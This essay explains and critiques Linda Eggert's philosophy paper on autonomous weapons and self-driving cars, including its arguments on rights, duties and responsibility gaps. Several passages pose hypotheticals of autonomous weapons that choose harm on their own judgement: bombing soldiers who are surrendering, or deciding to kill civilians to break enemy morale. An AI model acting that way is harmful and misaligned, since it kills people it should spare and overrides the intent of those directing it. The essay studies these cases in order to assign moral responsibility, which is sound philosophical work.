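# Linda Eggert's "Autonomised harming": the ethics of letting machines decide whom to harm

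## What the paper asks, and how a machine without duties can wrong anyone

Autonomised harming is harm in which an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whether to harm and whom. The term comes from Linda Eggert's *Autonomised harming*, an open-access article in moral philosophy about self-driving cars and autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Philosophical Studies* published the article online on 12 July 2023 and later placed it in volume 182, dated 2025.

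Eggert completed a doctorate in political theory at Oxford and held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford before becoming an Early Career Fellow at Oxford in 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Linda Eggert*. She held that post when the article appeared, and Stanford University's *Linda Eggert* now lists her as an assistant professor of philosophy. Most of her publications concern rescue, defensive force and compensation rather than technology, and the article draws on that background to discuss machines. It is also part of a longer project on "The Ethics of Delegating to AI", for which the University of Oxford's *Dr Linda Eggert named AI2050 Early Career Fellow by Schmidt Sciences* (2024) announced philanthropic funding.

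Eggert argues that moral principles about when people may harm one another do not carry over unchanged to machines, because those principles depend on who has rights and who has duties, and a machine has neither. She also argues that letting machines make such decisions may sacrifice things of moral value even where it saves lives, including a decision-maker who cares about getting the decision right and a wrongdoer who can answer for a wrong. She treats these losses as pro tanto reasons against it, which other considerations can outweigh, and does not argue for a ban.

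Public debate about these machines mostly concerns outcomes. Supporters expect fewer road deaths and fewer civilian casualties, and critics fear weapons that run out of control or cars that sacrifice some people to save others. Eggert asks what matters besides outcomes. In a footnote she describes the article as broadly non-consequentialist, meaning that it assumes the rightness of an act depends on more than its results. She says she will not defend that assumption, so the article offers no argument against the view that only consequences count. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she called her approach pluralistic because it considers consequences as well as rights and fairness.

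Eggert also excludes merely automated harm and harm by remote control, where a person picks the target and the machine carries out the choice. She uses "autonomy" to mean a machine's significant degree of independence from human agency, resulting from an earlier human decision, and not Kant's sense of acting out of respect for duty. She considers only narrow AI, systems built for a specific task such as identifying hostile targets. She mostly asks what she calls second-order questions. These are closer to asking whether the principles that govern when a driver should swerve apply to a car at all, and what would make the car's decision the right one. Whether the car should swerve is a first-order question.

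### Rights, duties and liability

The right at issue is a claim on other people. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's right to her wages and her employer's duty to pay them are the same relation, described from each side. Likewise, your right not to be killed is other people's duty not to kill you.

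In the encyclopedia entry *Self-defense*, Parry and Frowe (2021) describe a case in which Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy at Victim's success, and Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Almost everyone except strict pacifists agrees that Victim may throw it. A common explanation is that Attacker has become liable to harm, meaning that by posing an unjust threat he has lost his right against the force needed to stop him, so the grenade does not wrong him. Liability is weaker than desert. As McMahan (2005) points out in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die, but liability gives no such reason.

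Victim has done nothing to become liable. If Attacker succeeds, he violates Victim's right, meaning that he acts against it without justification. Someone who acts against a right with justification infringes it instead. McMahan's example is a pilot in a just war who bombs a military facility near a border, knowing that the blast will also kill innocent civilians on the other side. If the target is important enough to make the raid proportionate, the pilot has what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, because he prevents much greater harm by harming people who have a right not to be harmed. He acts permissibly but still wrongs the civilians.

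Whether an act is permissible and whether it wrongs its victim are therefore separate questions. Eggert notes that pointless harm to a liable person may also be impermissible without wronging him. Her puzzle about machines concerns whether the victim is wronged.

### Agency Without Duties

People who can act autonomously normally also have moral duties. Eggert thinks that machines can act independently of human agents without being bound by such duties, and she calls this Agency Without Duties.

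1. A right not to be harmed corresponds to a duty not to harm, so an agent violates the right only by breaching the duty.
2. Only responsible agents have such duties, and responsible agency requires certain powers of understanding and control. Young children and non-human animals lack them.
3. Algorithms lack them too, so algorithms have no duties.
4. In some cases an autonomous system may act so independently of people that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty either.
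5. In those cases nobody has breached a duty. How, then, can a person whom the machine kills, and who had a right not to be killed, be the victim of a rights violation?

Eggert's question is about violations of rights, but it also applies to infringements. To infringe a right is also to do something one had a duty to the right-holder not to do, but with a good enough reason. If a machine has no duties, it cannot justifiably wrong civilians as the pilot in McMahan's example does. Neither of moral theory's two terms for harming a person who is not liable, "violation" and "infringement", would then apply to what the machine does.

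The second premise needs more scrutiny than Eggert gives it. She takes the powers of understanding and control from theories of punishment, especially that of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and it is not obvious that the conditions for punishing someone are also conditions for that person having duties. A soldier who kills a prisoner under extreme duress may escape all punishment, yet we would still say he had a duty not to do it. Eggert therefore also needs the claim that an agent who cannot recognise a right at all cannot have a duty to respect it. This is a mainstream view, and she presents it as one. It is enough to support the puzzle, though someone who rejects it could reject the argument on that ground.

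### Three ways out

The Bad Luck Approach accepts this result. On this view, a person killed by an autonomous weapon has suffered a misfortune, like someone killed by a landslide or a shark, and nobody has wronged her. Eggert thinks an innocent person run over by a trolley that the wind set moving has had bad luck, but that someone hit by a self-driving car is in a different position, which also differs from that of someone hit by a reckless driver. She also objects to the approach's implications, because she holds that people's rights should still determine whether harming them is permissible and whether it wrongs them, and that harming people who have not lost their rights should carry weighty consequences, such as obligations to compensate.

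I do not think that this refutes the Bad Luck Approach. Eggert herself only calls it inadequate and says that "presumably" we want to be able to say that such victims suffer a transgression of their rights, but wanting to say so does not show that it is true. The appeal to compensation is also weaker than it looks, because people can owe compensation without having infringed a right. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, discusses a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some of another person's, leaving her enough. McMahan believes that her right to exclude the diabetic lapses because of his need, so he does not infringe it, but that he clearly still owes her compensation. A defender of the Bad Luck Approach could say something similar about the victims of machines.

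The observation that a car is unlike the wind does seem right. But part of that difference is surely that people built the car, sold it and put it on the road. If the intuition comes from that, it gives us reason to look harder for a human wrong rather than to conclude that the car has committed one.

The Thomsonian Approach gives up the first premise instead. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that one can violate a right without being at fault, and even without acting. In her best-known example, which McMahan retells, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you impale him on your sun umbrella. Most people think that you may. Thomson explains this by saying that the falling man, though he has done nothing, would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, and so lacks a right not to be killed by you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense*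 includes a version from Robert Nozick with no villain, in which the wind blows a person down a well towards someone trapped at the bottom. If even a person blown by the wind can violate a right, a machine presumably can too, and its victims would have the stronger claims to compensation that go with a violated right.

Eggert brings in McMahan's reply, which works from Thomson's own definition of a right. For Thomson, a person's having a right just is other people's being under certain moral constraints. But a constraint can apply only to what a responsible agent does. It cannot apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither of them can violate a right, and the man falling off the cliff is no more an agent, as he falls, than the boulder is. McMahan's 1994 article adds an awkward consequence in a footnote. If violating a right takes no responsible agency, if third parties may defend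 the rights of those who cannot defend themselves, and if animals have rights, then we may always stop carnivores from killing their prey. (Eggert cites Thomson's book *The Realm of Rights* for the account of defensive harm. McMahan takes that account from Thomson's 1991 article "Self-Defense", and takes from the book the definition of a right that he turns against it.)

As McMahan himself later said, the objection does not refute a rights-based account of self-defence, only its implication that people like the falling man are liable. But that implication is what made the account attractive for Eggert's purpose. She tentatively concludes that the approach would need a new category of moral agency for machines, which could violate duties but not meaningfully discharge them. The approach also faces a difficulty she does not raise. She turned to Thomson to avoid treating a death by machine like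 a death by boulder, but a theory that requires no agency in a rights violator has no obvious way to distinguish the two.

The remaining response, the Moral Room Approach, is for engineers to build machines that act as though they had duties. The name comes from an adaptation of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In the adaptation, which Eggert credits to Hardalupas (2018), in *A Systematic Account of Machine Moral Agency*, the person receives moral problems and uses a moral rulebook to produce moral decisions. A weapon built this way would behave as though it "knew" that civilians have a right not to be harmed. Another machine might behave as though it were following Kant's categorical imperative.

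Eggert rejects this because she takes complying with a duty to mean deliberately doing what morality requires while aware of the alternatives one is passing up. A machine that follows rules would not act for the right reasons. It would also lack moral receptiveness, which is the ability to perceive and reason about what is morally at stake, together with the desire to get it right.

Her account of compliance is demanding. A driver who stops at a crossing out of habit, or from fear of a fine, has done all that the pedestrian had a right to. Eggert can answer that the driver is at least capable of seeing why the pedestrian matters, but then her argument depends on that capacity, which returns us to the second premise. I think the Moral Room Approach fails to answer this puzzle for a simpler reason. If the weapon follows its rulebook for a year and then mistakes a farmer for a soldier and kills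 him, it has departed from a rule that its designers wrote. That doesn't tell us whether it has breached a duty to the farmer, which is what we wanted to know. Good rules may well reduce such deaths, and that is an excellent reason to write them.

### The designer and the commander

Most readers will object that people build and launch these machines. If a machine kills an innocent person, the designer or the commander must have breached a duty, and that person, not the machine, violated the victim's right.

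This reply is correct in many cases, and Eggert raises it herself. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from farmers is reckless, and a manufacturer who skips the tests that would have revealed a fault in the braking software is negligent. Their victims have suffered an ordinary rights violation, even though the machine has no duties. Eggert goes further in a footnote answering an anonymous reviewer, where she says that if people have control over a weapon and fail to step in, the harm it does may count as their wrongful omission.

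So to pose the puzzle, we need a case in which everybody behaved well. The nearest human parallel is McMahan's conscientious driver, who maintains his car and drives alertly but, in freak circumstances, loses control with a pedestrian in the way. The driver is not culpable, but McMahan holds him responsible for the threat because he chose to drive for his own ends, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. McMahan contrasts him with a man who presses "send" on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. This man is not responsible and does not wrong the person the bomb kills, because pressing a button on a phone is not the kind of act that endangers people and he could not have foreseen the danger.

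Someone who puts a self-driving car on the road, or activates a weapon, looks much more like the driver than like the man with the phone. Launching a weapon is an especially clear case of a risk-imposing activity. If McMahan is right, a human being is responsible for nearly every autonomised harm, including those for which nobody is to blame.

This does not fully settle the matter, because being responsible for a threat is different from breaching a duty. McMahan says that the driver acts without objective justification, since it is not justifiable to drive a car that is in fact about to go out of control. On that view, it is natural to say that the driver blamelessly breaches a duty, as does a careful commander whose weapon misfires. Others assess conduct by the evidence the agent had. On the culpability account of liability, as the encyclopedia's *Self-Defense* describes it, such a driver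 acts permissibly given her evidence and is not liable. If duties also depend on evidence, neither she nor the careful commander has breached one. How many cases Eggert's puzzle covers therefore depends on an older dispute, not specific to machines, about whether duties depend on the facts or on the agent's evidence.

Responsibility might also fail to trace back to the designer in another way, which I think is the one Eggert mainly has in mind. McMahan asks whether a murderer's mother is responsible for the threat her son poses, given that she chose to have a child and any child has a tiny chance of growing up to kill. He says she obviously isn't, because having him does not cause his later acts in the way that would make her responsible for them. If a machine's decisions were as much its own as the son's are, its designer might be in the mother's position. But the son is a moral agent who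 wrongs his victim himself, so we can explain how the victim was wronged without holding his mother responsible. Eggert's puzzle requires a machine that is independent enough for its maker not to be responsible for what it does, as the son is, but as incapable of having duties as the tiger.

Eggert does not claim to know whether such machines exist. She treats a machine's agency as fundamentally its own "for the sake of argument", and grants in note 2 that if this agency is straightforwardly reducible to human agency, the questions it raises will be more familiar. In note 9 she adds that if the duties of designers or programmers constrained a system's agency, its actions would not be autonomous in the sense that concerns her.

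Note 9 reserves the relevant kind of autonomy for systems that human duties do not constrain. This protects Agency Without Duties from the obvious reply that human beings violate the victims' rights. At the start of the article, however, autonomised harming covers every case in which an algorithm decides whether and whom to harm, including cases involving a car with negligently written software. On that broader definition, human beings plainly do violate the rights of many victims. The puzzle is real on the narrower definition, but it remains to be shown that any car or weapon now in use gives rise to it.

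## Whether machines should follow the same moral rules as people

Even if a machine has no duties, its designers must give it some rules to follow, and the obvious candidates are the rules people already have. On this view, a weapon should obey the rules that bind a soldier, and a self-driving car the rules that bind a driver. Eggert calls this narrow alignment, to distinguish it from the larger problem of aligning a superintelligent AI's values with ours. There are good reasons for this view. A pedestrian has the same interest in staying alive whether a person or a machine is driving. And if a state could write laxer rules for its machines than for its troops, it would have a reason to use machines to do what its troops were forbidden to do.

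The roboticist Ron Arkin holds that autonomous weapons "must be constrained to adhere to the same laws as humans" or stay off the battlefield. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, a short paper on the laws of war, quotes him as an example of a widely shared worry. But Arkin's sentence only sets a minimum. Someone who wants stricter rules for machines can accept it, since a machine that follows stricter rules will generally follow the ordinary ones too. Eggert's real opponents think the ordinary rules are enough. They include the United States, Russia and India, which were resisting a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough.

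### Drivers and soldiers

Most of us think that a person need not give up her life to save five strangers, and may, within limits, put herself first. But a state has to count all its citizens' lives equally. Eggert therefore asks whether a government should let owners set their cars to favour the passenger or require every car to minimise harm impartially. She calls this the Problem of Partiality, and leaves open whether manufacturers, regulators or owners have the authority to decide. She claims only that if the law must stop cars from doing for their passengers what the passengers could permissibly do for themselves, then different principles apply to cars and drivers.

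The public feels the conflict too. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to save its occupants.

A driver's permission to favour herself is narrower than it first seems. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may drive on in the second case but may not push the boulder in the first, although he and Victor stand to lose the same in both.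 So his permission is mainly a permission not to rescue. A driver who saves herself by swerving into a pedestrian who was in no danger looks like Bob pushing the boulder, and if she may not do that, she has no permission to swerve that her car would lack.

The remaining gap seems to depend on who is deciding. A government that sets speed limits for human drivers must also count everyone equally, and nobody concludes from this that human driving has special moral rules. Eggert partly concedes this in a note. She says the problem may just be the familiar tension between individual rights and the general good, but that her point stands if self-driving cars make that tension worse.

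Eggert argues that the principles for autonomous weapons must be considerably stricter than those for soldiers, because a machine cannot have an excuse. Many soldiers who kill innocent people act under duress, or know too little to work out who has a right not to be harmed, and we blame them less or not at all. Nobody can blame a machine, so excuses do not apply to it. She infers that what is excusable in a soldier must remain impermissible for a weapon. A piece on automated cars from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society similarly argues that we may forgive a driver's bad split-second swerve, but that programmers do not have the same excuse.

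As it stands, the argument does not show that different principles of permissibility apply to machines and people. Like the soldier who kills a prisoner under duress, a terrified conscript who shoots a farmer he takes for a sniper may escape blame, but he has still done something impermissible. He broke the rule against killing people who have done nothing to lose their right to life, and designers could give a machine that same rule. A weapon aligned with soldiers' moral principles would follow the rule rather than imitate the conscript. The argument does give designers a good reason not to copy the lapses we forgive.

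A better argument for different rules is that soldiers are permitted to do some things because their own lives are at stake. When someone approaches a soldier's checkpoint and ignores a warning, the soldier may not be able to wait until he is certain of the threat. A machine at the same checkpoint can wait, because it has no life to lose. This affects what each is permitted to do, not only questions of blame, but the difference disappears if the machine is guarding people.

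### What the laws of war permit

Eggert's *Handle With Care*, published the year before *Autonomised harming*, contains a stronger version of the argument because it concerns legal permissions. International humanitarian law governs how armies fight once a war has begun. Its principle of distinction forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and its principle of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Critics often doubt that a machine could apply either principle. Eggert argues that even a weapon that never broke them could kill wrongfully on a massive scale, because the law permits much wrongful killing.

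The legal test of proportionality weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, regardless of what the advantage is for. Eggert points out that Russian soldiers in Ukraine act within their legal rights when they kill civilians, so long as they do not intend the deaths and judge them necessary and proportionate to what Russia gains. She calls this morally absurd, since no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal. The law also allows soldiers on each side to kill soldiers on the other, so an invader may lawfully kill a defender who has done nothing to lose his right to life.

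Eggert thinks the law is right to let human soldiers kill enemy soldiers, even those who are morally innocent. It is often hard to be certain which side has a just cause, and soldiers in battle can rarely judge the moral standing of each person they face. Some soldiers fight under duress or because they were lied to, like the Russians who believed they were freeing Ukraine from fascists. It would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. But a robot is neither innocent nor culpable, and it has none of the fear and confusion that make it hard for soldiers to do the right thing. Eggert therefore concludes that lawmakers should not extend the permission to machines.

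Excuses can give lawmakers a reason not to prohibit an act, even though they cannot make it morally permissible. That reason no longer applies when no human needs the excuse.

But some reasons for a permissive law have nothing to do with soldiers' psychology. Governments will disagree about who is in the right whatever weapons they use, and if the law let only the just side's machines fire, every government would claim to be the just side. *Just War Theory*, a survey of the philosophical debate, reports that most philosophers who reject the moral case for the laws of war would still keep the laws, because states would not agree to anything stricter and attempts at change would undermine the law's authority. Eggert needs some reason to think that states would accept stricter rules for machines than for troops. She could perhaps reply that no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons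 when she wrote, so states would be adding rules rather than replacing existing ones.

A law based on individual rights would also have to settle whom a machine may shoot. Eggert considers allowing harm only where the target is overwhelmingly likely to be morally liable. If only culpable people are liable, the defenders of a Ukrainian town could not use an autonomous weapon against an advancing conscript who had been deceived, though they could lawfully shoot him themselves. If responsibility for an unjust threat is enough, as McMahan believes, the conscript may be a legitimate target, but somebody would have to establish which side is unjust before the weapon could fire.

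Eggert suggests starting from human rights law, which protects individuals better and also applies outside war, where police might use such weapons. One possibility is separate bodies of law for soldiers and machines, though she admits this seems impossibly impractical. She leans towards giving human rights more weight in armed conflict generally. In the meantime, states could limit autonomous weapons to attacking property or using non-lethal force. She returned to the subject in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Rights", which Stanford University lists as a 2024 chapter in *AI Morality*.

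Others have since taken similar approaches. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) announced a report that found these weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, in both peace and war. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also oppose autonomous weapons, even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. They base their case on a capacity that human soldiers have, whereas *Handle With Care* relies on the rights of the victims.

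### Double Divergence

Eggert combines her comparisons into a claim she calls Double Divergence. First, if the arguments from partiality and excuses work, a car's principles differ from a driver's in the same situation, and a weapon's differ from a soldier's. Second, the principles for cars differ from those for weapons. Eggert holds that a single morality covers the road and the battlefield for people, so whatever justifies defending yourself at home also justifies it in war. She thinks this is false for machines, because a car's crash software must aim to minimise harm overall, while a weapon must attack only people who are liable. She concludes that these fundamentally different objectives require different principles.

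But a human driver and a human soldier also have different jobs, and Eggert thinks one morality governs both. It is also doubtful that a car should simply minimise harm. Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both point out that people in real crashes, unlike those in standard trolley cases, may not be equally innocent. If a reckless motorist causes an emergency, it seems fair for him to bear more of the risk than a careful cyclist. A car that took this into account would be judging liability, which Eggert reserves for weapons when she contrasts them with cars.

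In note 34 Eggert says it may be more precise to hold that the same principles apply to people and machines but yield different permissions, because the agents differ. She calls this distinction merely semantic. It is for engineers, who can't simply copy a driver's permissions into a car either way, but it matters a good deal for moral theory. A parent may favour her own child where a judge may not, yet we don't conclude that parents and judges have separate moralities. If machines are like this, Double Divergence is no reason to treat them as a distinct area of morality, which Eggert suggests we might have to do.

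Some just war theorists also reject her premise that one morality governs war and ordinary life. *Just War Theory* lists features that they think make killing in war different, including its scale, the political goods at stake, the uncertainty of battle, international law and the involvement of organised groups. *War by Agreement*, for example, grounds the accepted rules of war in a fair and mutually beneficial agreement. On such views, the principles for humans already differ between the road and the battlefield, so a similar difference for machines would be unsurprising.

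Eggert acknowledges in a note that traditional just war theorists may find her problem less troubling. They would also object to *Handle With Care*. They believe that soldiers on both sides are morally permitted to kill one another, and if that is right, many of the lawful killings she counts as wrongful are not wrongful.

### Autonomising and the robot on the footbridge

Philosophers usually distinguish doing harm, as when Bob pushes the boulder, from allowing it, as when he drives on. If machines did need a moral category of their own, it could be "autonomising", which Eggert proposes as a third mode of agency. It might combine the moral weight of doing harm with the recognition, usually associated with allowing harm, that what we do is different from what happens.

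It is hard to see how this combination would work. If autonomising a harm is as hard to justify as doing it directly, the new category makes no difference to what we may do. If it is easier to justify, people can meet a lower moral standard by handing the act to a machine.

Existing categories may also apply more widely than Eggert allows. Woollard gives the example of a driver who is too scared to swerve when his car skids towards a pedestrian. We would say the driver does harm, even though he merely fails to act, because we treat the car as an extension of his body. Nobody has quite this relationship to a driverless car. Woollard thinks we may need conventions about whether to treat some person as doing what the car does or to treat the car as an agent in its own right. She rejects the view that constraints against doing harm do not apply to driverless cars. On her account, those constraints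 exist because our bodies would not really belong to us if others could interfere with them whenever they liked, and a pedestrian's body belongs to him whether or not anyone is driving the car.

In a puzzle Eggert calls Perverting Permissibility, an act forbidden to a person might become permissible when a machine does it. In the standard trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which most people think is wrong. A common explanation is that pushing him uses him as a means of saving the others.

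Eggert thinks that pushing the man is wrong at least partly for agent-centred reasons. Being used is bad for him, but using him also reflects badly on whoever does it. Suppose a robot is on the bridge in your place. If the push was wrong for agent-centred reasons, and these apply only to human agents, it may be permissible for the robot to push him. It would then be hard to explain why we may not put the robot there. Yet if you may not push the man yourself, it is equally hard to see why you may have a robot do it.

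How serious this is depends on how much of the wrong is agent-centred. If pushing the man is wrong because he has a claim against being used, he has that claim whether a person or a machine pushes him. The case may also be a poor guide. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, urges machine ethicists to discount intuitions about trolley cases.

It is also odd to say that the robot has permission to push the man, and Eggert sets aside what that could mean. A landslide that kills one person and happens to divert a flood from five others does nothing impermissible, but we wouldn't say that it acted permissibly. If machines have no duties, the same is true of the robot, and although nothing forbids it to push the man, that doesn't give anyone permission to put it on the bridge.

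We can then locate the agent-centred wrong in the person who deploys the machine. Woollard discusses an argument by the philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who think that machines are not agents and that the only moral claims about what they do concern how good or bad the outcomes are. They nevertheless find it hard to see why designing and deploying a machine that will kill Agatha is any less wrong than killing her yourself. Similarly, someone who stations a robot on the bridge to push the man is using him as a means, just as if they had pushed him with a pole.

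This is convincing when the deployer knows what the robot will do and to whom. It is less convincing if a city buys a thousand rescue robots that maximise the number of lives saved, and nobody is thinking about footbridge cases. The city's officials do not intend any particular person's death. Nyholm recounts a similar case that Kamm imagined in 1996, in which the makers of an ambulance must program it in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if this means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so.

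They might even appeal to an argument in one of Eggert's own notes. She thinks that the risk of dying as a side effect of impartial crash software may be justifiable if people stand to benefit from the software and would reasonably consent to the risk. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case has a 5/6 chance of dying without the robot and a 1/6 chance with it, so on expected benefit alone, having the robot is much better. Eggert's argument excludes the robot only because she limits it to side effects, so she needs a distinction between means and side effects that still holds when a machine does the killing.

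### Bombing, opacity and "never kill civilians"

That distinction is harder to apply when nobody knows why the machine acted. Eggert uses two standard cases. A tactical bomber, like McMahan's pilot, attacks an unjust enemy's weapons factory knowing that nearby civilians will die. A terror bomber deliberately kills civilians to demoralise the enemy.

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians. If it was targeting the factory for a just cause and calculated that the deaths were an unavoidable and proportionate side effect, there may be a lesser-evil justification. If it attacked innocent people because it malfunctioned or someone hacked it, and hit the factory only incidentally, causing the deaths was wrong. The damage could look the same in both cases. Machines may have objectives rather than intentions, and their decisions may be too opaque for anyone to tell which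 objective produced the strike. Eggert also raises the possibility that making such decisions transparent enough to justify could make them less accurate.

An autonomous weapon's opacity may be less of an obstacle to judging an attack than this suggests. Without examining the weapon's software, investigators can find out how many civilians lived near the factory, how much the factory mattered to the war and what the commander ordered. Whatever happened in the software, a commander who sends the weapon to destroy the factory is a tactical bomber, and a hacker who turns it on civilians to spread fear is a terror bomber.

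The case is harder when the machine chooses the means. Suppose a commander orders a system to break the enemy's will to fight, expecting it to attack barracks and supply depots, but it calculates that killing civilians would work better and kills them. Their deaths are a means to that end, as in terror bombing, but no human intended to use them that way. The commander may have been reckless, but recklessness is a different wrong from intentionally using people as a means.

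Eggert suggests that we may avoid Perverting Permissibility by focusing on the victims, for instance with the rule "never kill civilians". This would stop the system in the last example without anyone needing to know whether a machine can have intentions. Taken literally, though, it would also forbid the tactical raid on the factory, which she treats as possibly justified. It would also fail to protect soldiers who have kept their right to life, whom *Handle With Care* is meant to cover. A similar rule for cars would be impossible to follow in a crash where someone will die whatever the car does.

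Perhaps Eggert means that machines should never target civilians. Then the raid may be permissible again, but the rule depends on the distinction between targeting people and killing them as a side effect, and machines were supposed to make that distinction problematic.

One way to save the rule is to apply that difference to plans instead of minds. Eggert observes in a note that if the one person on the side track ran away, we would be happier. The same is true of the civilians near the factory, because the raid would succeed just as well without them. But if the man on the footbridge escapes, nothing stops the trolley. Designers could try to forbid any plan that works only because it harms someone who is not liable. That would rule out pushing the man and terrorising civilians, while the raid on the factory would still have to be proportionate. They might not be able to build this, since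 Eggert doubts that either hand-written rules or machine learning could capture the difference between the two trolley cases.

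## Whether having someone to hold accountable can matter more than reducing harm

However good a weapon's rules are, it will sometimes kill people it should have spared. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an airborne weapon whose artificial intelligence decides to bomb a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and shown that they want to surrender. The weapon hasn't malfunctioned. It fully understands the situation and acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the weapon does it.

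The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the commanding officer becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses its own targets. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that go astray, but shells do not choose their targets. Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that matters morally. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare a life.

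Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which we cannot properly hold either a person or the machine morally responsible. Sparrow believes that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He thinks the relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He allows for accidents, but thinks it wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them and too little to be held responsible for what they do.

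### Is there a gap?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that responsibility gaps can occur. When two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Child soldiers are different because somebody arms them, so Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. Similarly, people who give a robot a task it lacks the competence to perform are responsible for the unjust killings that follow.

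According to Eggert, Simpson and Müller hold that we can trace autonomised harms to people closely enough to hold those people responsible. That fits part of their article, but they also describe and accept a different gap, which they call a blameworthiness gap. An engineer who builds a bridge to a sensible standard is not to blame if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, because a stronger bridge would have used resources needed elsewhere. Similarly, if the right standard for robots allows them to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame for that one death, even though it transgresses the victim's rights. For Simpson and Müller, the crucial question is whether robots distribute risk fairly, and they explicitly say it is not whether someone is responsible for every death.

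The third position in Eggert's survey is Robillard's. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he finds it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions for which it is not responsible. Either the machine is a genuine agent, which bears responsibility and may have rights, or it is a social institution in physical form. In a blog post based on the article, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he says it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of procedures. If the result is a wrongful death, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they should have known and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the death, it was a genuine accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure, and the resulting gap in responsibility is harmless.

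Eggert thinks all three positions assume what she calls the Accountability Condition, that whether it is permissible to use these machines depends partly on whether someone can be held accountable. This fits Sparrow's view, but Robillard isn't troubled by accidents for which nobody is accountable, and Simpson and Müller defend robots that would cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. They might all accept a weaker condition, that somebody must be accountable for the decision to use the weapon. Simpson and Müller would blame officials who failed to regulate robots, engineers who built them badly and officers who used them outside their limits.

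More recent work also disputes the gap. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm if they deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable, and that designers, manufacturers and operators share this responsibility. He allows that there may still be a legal gap, and he would prohibit weapons that no human can override, so someone can deny the moral gap and still oppose the weapons. In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many. This abundance may be little comfort to a victim's family if those responsible all blame one another.

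Miller's argument is most convincing when the people in charge ignored a danger. If they tested the weapon thoroughly and had good reason to use it, they resemble McMahan's conscientious driver, who is responsible for the threat he poses but not to blame for it. So there is probably a gap in blame, but a gap in responsibility is much harder to find when somebody chose to deploy the weapon.

### Compensation, acceptance and fault

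Eggert argues that even if Sparrow's responsibility gap is real, it need not prevent compensation. People are liable to punishment only if they are culpable, and culpable only if they are morally responsible, but they can owe compensation without being either. They may owe it because they caused the harm, belong to a community that did, or benefited from an injustice. When the perpetrators of a historical injustice are dead, their victims may still have claims that others must meet. Eggert concludes that the gap need not trouble us if we are not concerned with punishment.

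This answers only part of Sparrow's complaint. An army could pay the relatives of the bombed soldiers generously and still be unable to tell them who decided to kill the men, or why. The relatives would lack an explanation, which is different from both compensation and punishment.

Eggert also considers an Acceptance View, on which users accept responsibility in advance, somewhat like signing a waiver, and cites Kiener for a similar view. The owner of a self-driving car might agree to compensate for any harm it causes because she benefits from it, especially if it puts her safety first. Eggert objects that we usually require beneficiaries to compensate others when they have benefited unjustly, or when we must divide a loss among people who are not liable and some have benefited more than others. Here the expected benefit may be what justifies using the machine. If a city buys driverless buses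 because they hit fewer pedestrians, the pedestrians benefit too, and it is unclear why the passengers in particular should compensate anyone the buses harm.

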